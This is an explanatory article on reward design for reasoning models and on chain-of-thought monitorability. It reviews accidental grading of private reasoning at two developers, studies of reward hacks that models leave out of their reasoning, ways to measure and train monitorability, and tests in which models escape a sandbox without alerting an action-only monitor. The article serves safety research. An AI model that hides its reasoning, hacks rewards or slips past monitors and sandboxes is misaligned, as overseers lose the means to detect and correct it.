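The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter reward model that gave the right label 83.9% of the time, then used it to train Qwen3-8B to write answers from fixed search results. On 512 questions, a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave an average label of 2.83 before training and 4.19 after. The reward did not include correctness, and the researchers do not claim that accuracy improved.

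An agent can increase this reward by citing extra copies of the same source, which add no evidence. When every search result is such a copy, citing one page earns 0.17 and citing a second earns 0.33. Convincing the reward model that the copies are independent would earn at least 0.50. After training, answers that relied on a single source fell from 42 to 4, while answers that cited several pages with one origin rose from 123 to 172. These counts don't prove that the model learned to pad its citations, because answers with no valid citation also fell, from 186 to 20, and many of the additional multi-page answers may have come from that group.

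Zhao and colleagues describe a more direct test but report no result from it. If all the support for a claim has one origin, a truthful answer cannot get a label above 3. A higher label means either that the judge made a mistake or that the agent has learned to present copies as independent confirmation.

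## What happens when the private reasoning itself is graded

The checks on search agents don't need the agent's private reasoning, but many step scorers read it. If their scores are part of the reward, the model may learn to write reasoning that scores well, and developers could then no longer rely on that reasoning to find out what the model is doing.

Suppose two rollouts answer the returns question with "yes" without looking anything up. One agent's reasoning says "I haven't checked, but most orders are still returnable", and the other's says "This order is inside the return window". A verifier gives both a 1, so neither gains an advantage. A judge that reads the reasoning might give the first 0.2 for admitting a guess and the second 0.8 for sounding sure. If these two rollouts form the group, their advantages are −1 and +1. Training then makes the candid reasoning rarer, although both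 agents guessed.

An outcome reward also changes the reasoning, but the wording can then affect the reward only through what the agent goes on to do.

In March 2025, OpenAI researchers reported that training a model against a monitor of its chain of thought can make misbehaviour harder to detect in the text without stopping it. They advised developers not to put strong optimisation pressure directly on the chain of thought. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reaffirmed in 2026 that it would not do this to its frontier reasoning models, even to make their reasoning shorter or more readable.

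The advice conflicts with some of the arguments for process rewards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in an issue brief that supervising the process may improve safety but may also require training the chain of thought. The brief leaves open whether developers should accept that drawback.

### Measuring monitorability

To tell whether training has damaged the chain of thought, developers need a measure of how useful it is to a monitor. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, propose three kinds of test:

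- In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to tell whether the change influenced the response.
- In a process test, the monitor has to identify steps the model took, such as the theorems it applied.
- In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to predict something about the result, such as whether the model will claim to have finished a task that lacked necessary information.

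In its simplest form, the score is the share of bad cases the monitor flags multiplied by the share of good cases it leaves alone. A monitor that flags 80% of the bad cases and leaves alone 90% of the good ones scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only actions, and that longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. Frontier models were generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

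### The accidental cases of 2026

Two developers graded private reasoning by mistake. Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, reviewed the first case in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A technical error exposed the chain of thought to the reward function in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error affected fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4's reasoning also reached graders, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to prevent this.

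Redwood Research thinks someone who knew what to look for could have found the error affecting 8% of samples by inspecting the reward function's input in 100 random samples. The chance that all 100 would look clean is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same inspection would miss an error affecting 0.01% of samples about 99% of the time. For rarer errors, developers can change only the reasoning in many stored trajectories and check whether the reward changes. Redwood guesses that a process to catch most such errors before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build.

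That review praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its own graders away from the chain of thought. OpenAI then built a system to detect when graders had seen the chain of thought, ran it on past training runs, and found that this had happened during the training of several released models. Redwood reports in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

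### How much harm the grading did

OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had a substantial effect, mainly because access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' rewards and the models' monitorability scores stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on its score, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

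Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused. The reviewer called the evidence only "moderately strong", because it rules out a large effect but not a small one acting over a very large training run.

OpenAI's comparison of graders was not very sensitive. Two graders that can't see the reasoning, given slightly different prompts, might disagree 3% of the time. Such a comparison would probably miss an effect of the reasoning on 1% of scores. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, which is the reviewer's guess, the effect would reach

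10,000,000,000,000 × 1.5% × 1% = 1.5 billion tokens

Even this reduced amount could exceed the training in almost all published research on how quickly monitorability declines.

The monitorability score could also miss the loss of rare remarks. Suppose a model mentioned a misaligned goal in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked down only those. They would make up 0.1% of 1.5% of all trajectories, or 15 in every million. (The review's figure is ten times as high.) The model might learn to leave out such remarks without changing the rest of its reasoning, so its score would stay the same. The reviewer estimated a roughly 3% chance that the grading had suppressed concerning remarks of this kind.

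In that scenario, a monitor would probably still catch a harmful action, because the model would still reason about how to carry it out. The developers would mainly lose early evidence that the model had bad goals. Later models that learn from its outputs might also inherit the fault.

OpenAI ran further experiments on when grading changes a chain of thought. All but one used more graded samples than any of the released models, and various amounts of training did not change the properties OpenAI examined. Redwood found this compelling for those properties, but noted that mentions of misaligned goals might change at a different speed during training. Redwood also said the published evidence would not convince a reader who suspected OpenAI of reporting selectively.

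Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), analyses a smaller, existing training run in which the grader could see the model's thoughts. The run was not part of any production model. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run with the thoughts hidden from the grader, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

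The comparison run makes this result better evidence of cause and effect than a rising rate alone. The result is compatible with OpenAI's findings, because the effect probably depends on how many rollouts the grader sees and how much the reasoning affects its scores. It also shows that the harm can be large enough to measure in ordinary training.

### When nobody grades the reasoning

Keeping the reasoning away from graders removes the direct pressure on it, and some results suggest that ordinary training then makes it easier to monitor. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can have this effect even though monitorability is not rewarded. Yu and colleagues' results on hard mathematics problems fit this account, since the reasoning became more useful as accuracy rose.

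The benefit seems to depend on the outcome reward being correct. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three open-weight models on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. On one task, the prompt asked for an answer below a word limit but the reward favoured answers above it. They trained control models on the same prompts with a correct reward. None of the rewards depended on the reasoning.

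| Final result, averaged over models and tasks | Correct reward | Faulty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs that count as reward hacks | 5% | 87% |
| Hacks that the monitor flagged | (not reported) | 18% |

The models mostly kept reasoning about the task in the prompt while their outputs did what the reward favored. For example, a model trained to exceed the word limit still wrote mainly about staying within it. The models weren't rewarded for hiding the hack in their reasoning, so pressure from a monitor can't explain the result. But these rewards contradicted the instructions outright, whereas a flawed verifier usually agrees with the task, so the 18% figure may not apply to ordinary training.

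Yan and Hewitt also tested a remedy. They showed a language model a range of rollouts with their rewards, had it describe what the reward seemed to favour, and put the description into the training prompts. The trained models then mentioned the faulty reward much more openly, and monitorability rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. The remedy makes hacking easier to see but isn't meant to prevent it.

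Training on outputs can also change the reasoning through spillover. The same parameters produce both kinds of text, so a model that learns to write confident, tidy answers may start to write its reasoning the same way. Redwood thinks it very plausible that spillover and fine-tuning on earlier models' outputs affect OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading does.

Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt similarly guesses that Anthropic's models put less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is largely because Anthropic's models don't distinguish strongly between the private text and the output, and sometimes think in the output. Both guesses are informed judgements rather than measurements. If they are right, a developer could hide the reasoning from every grader and still lose much of its value.

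### Rewarding reasoning for being informative

Some researchers would rather train for monitorability than only try to protect it. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, start from how much the reasoning reveals beyond what the prompt already does. Let X be the prompt, Z the reasoning, O the output, and Y the property a monitor looks for, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. They proved that

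gain in a perfect monitor's accuracy from reading Z ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

Here I is the mutual information, the average amount that knowing Z reduces uncertainty about Y when the prompt is already known. If the mutual information is 0.02, reading the reasoning can raise accuracy by at most 0.2.

A developer rarely knows in advance which Y will matter. The researchers therefore reward the information that the reasoning gives about the whole output, which splits into two parts:

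I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X)

Training could raise only the second part. For example, the reasoning might reveal a program's variable names but not whether the program cheats. It would then be informative about O but useless to the monitor, so informative reasoning is necessary for monitoring but not sufficient.

The reward for rollout i compares the output's probability after its own reasoning with the average probability after each of the n pieces of reasoning in its GRPO group:

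reward = (1 ÷ output length) × [log p(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log((1/n) × Σₖ p(oᵢ | x, zₖ))]

Suppose rollouts A, B and C from the returns question each end in a one-token answer. A reasons carefully to "yes", B writes little and guesses "yes", and C misreads the date and says "no". The probability that the model would answer "yes" is 0.98 after A's reasoning, 0.60 after B's and 0.04 after C's (these numbers are invented).

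| Rollout | Answer | Probability after its own reasoning | Average over the group | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 0.98 | 0.54 | +0.60 |
| B | Yes | 0.60 | 0.54 | +0.11 |
| C | No | 0.96 | 0.46 | +0.74 |

C earns the most, because a monitor that reads its reasoning can predict the unusual answer. The reward doesn't measure whether the reasoning is correct, so it needs to be combined with an outcome reward or some other training. If all three agents had reasoned like A, each would earn zero, because each agent's reasoning would predict the answer equally well. The method therefore provides little training signal when the output is short and always the same.

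*Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) uses no behaviour labels and no monitor, so the training doesn't reward the model for satisfying a particular reader. A model might still develop a private code that links its reasoning to its outputs. The method discourages this by penalising the model when the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning change. It also gives the same reward to the most informative quarter of each group, which focuses training on the least informative reasoning.

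They tested this on a small model that they had trained to evade a chain-of-thought monitor.

| Later training | Hacks flagged | Other solutions wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| Information reward, no penalty | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Information reward with the penalty | 37.4% | 3.9% |

A reward for longer reasoning raised the share of flagged hacks to only 3.9%, so length doesn't explain the improvement. The penalty made the monitor much more useful, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of the hacks.

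In another test, the researchers first trained a 120-billion-parameter model to keep its reasoning short. A judge model's average rating of its monitorability fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4 on a set of science questions. The information reward recovered 56.3% of that loss while keeping 80.2% of the token reduction. On AIME problems, it recovered only 23.6% of the loss, so the abstract's claim that the method recovers "most or all" of the lost monitorability doesn't hold for every test.

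### Monitorability in late 2026

Newer models may be getting harder to monitor, regardless of what their graders see. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, tracked two abilities that could make a chain of thought less useful for monitoring: solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning contains when asked.

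The first ability grew as base models got better at predicting text, and some architectural changes also increased it. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. This is less reassuring than OpenAI's March 2026 report that models controlled their reasoning poorly and that more post-training quickly reduced that control.

Both abilities are indirect measures, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of control and the monitoring test. And a model that can control its reasoning on request may never do so in ordinary work.

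The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar trend when it tested models before release. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing out its working, up from a limit of about 6 minutes for earlier models.

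Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI did not measure how often models leave content out without being told to.

Monitoring actions alone has become harder too. In AISI's weakest simulated sandbox (a restricted test environment), 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without alerting a monitor with access only to its actions, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure comes from a pre-release version without safeguards and excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

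### Three policies for grading

Developers who want to reward more than the final answer can let their graders see different things.

| What the grader sees | Example at the returns desk | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and results | Whether the agent opened the order and the current policy | It can't tell whether the agent used what it read |
| A separate written explanation | A note giving the delivery date and the rule | The note may not describe how the agent decided |
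| A narrow property of the reasoning | How well the reasoning predicts the answer | The training changes the record that monitors rely on |

Many process rewards, such as checks on retrieved evidence and programs that score moves, do not need the private reasoning, so they can be based on actions and results alone. In the example of the two guesses, a judge that saw only the empty list of lookups would penalize both agents equally, and neither would have an incentive to change its wording. Developers would have to remove the reasoning from every judge's input and test that it was gone, because in both accidental cases graders received text they should not have seen.

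Hiding private reasoning from the judge does more harm on some tasks than on others. For a returns question, the tool record contains nearly everything a judge needs. But a research agent's reason for running an odd experiment may appear only in its private reasoning, and a judge that can't see it could easily penalize a good idea. Hiding the reasoning also doesn't prevent spillover, or the mismatch that Yan and Hewitt found under faulty rewards.

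After finishing its private reasoning, the agent can give the grader some of the missing reasons in a separate explanation. The grader scores only that explanation. DeepSeek's grading of written proofs is similar, because a proof is written for others to read. If an agent's explanation states a delivery date, for example, a program can check it against the order record. A monitor can also compare the explanation with the ungraded reasoning and investigate if they disagree.

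A model's explanation of its decision may still be a justification invented afterwards, so its persuasiveness should count for little unless the tool record supports it. Spillover into private reasoning is also a greater concern when grading explanations than when grading database updates, because explanations resemble that reasoning more closely. Guan and colleagues found that asking a model follow-up questions improved monitoring. Developers can ask such questions after training, without rewarding the answers.

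Grading narrow properties of the reasoning carries the most direct risk, and even a harmless-sounding property can do damage. The penalty for long reasoning had nothing to do with misbehaviour, yet it lowered the monitorability rating. The information reward and Yu and colleagues' added reward for causally important reasoning both increased monitorability. These rewards depend on whether the text helps to predict an answer rather than on whether a judge likes its content.

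The evidence for these rewards comes from much less training than a frontier model receives. Anwar and colleagues concede that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. They found no meaningful increase in this ability on one set of science questions after accounting for length. That is encouraging, but those questions cover little of what an agent does. Before using such a reward, a developer could repeat Google's comparison by training two otherwise similar models, one with the reward and one without, and counting the reward hacks that each leaves out of its reasoning.
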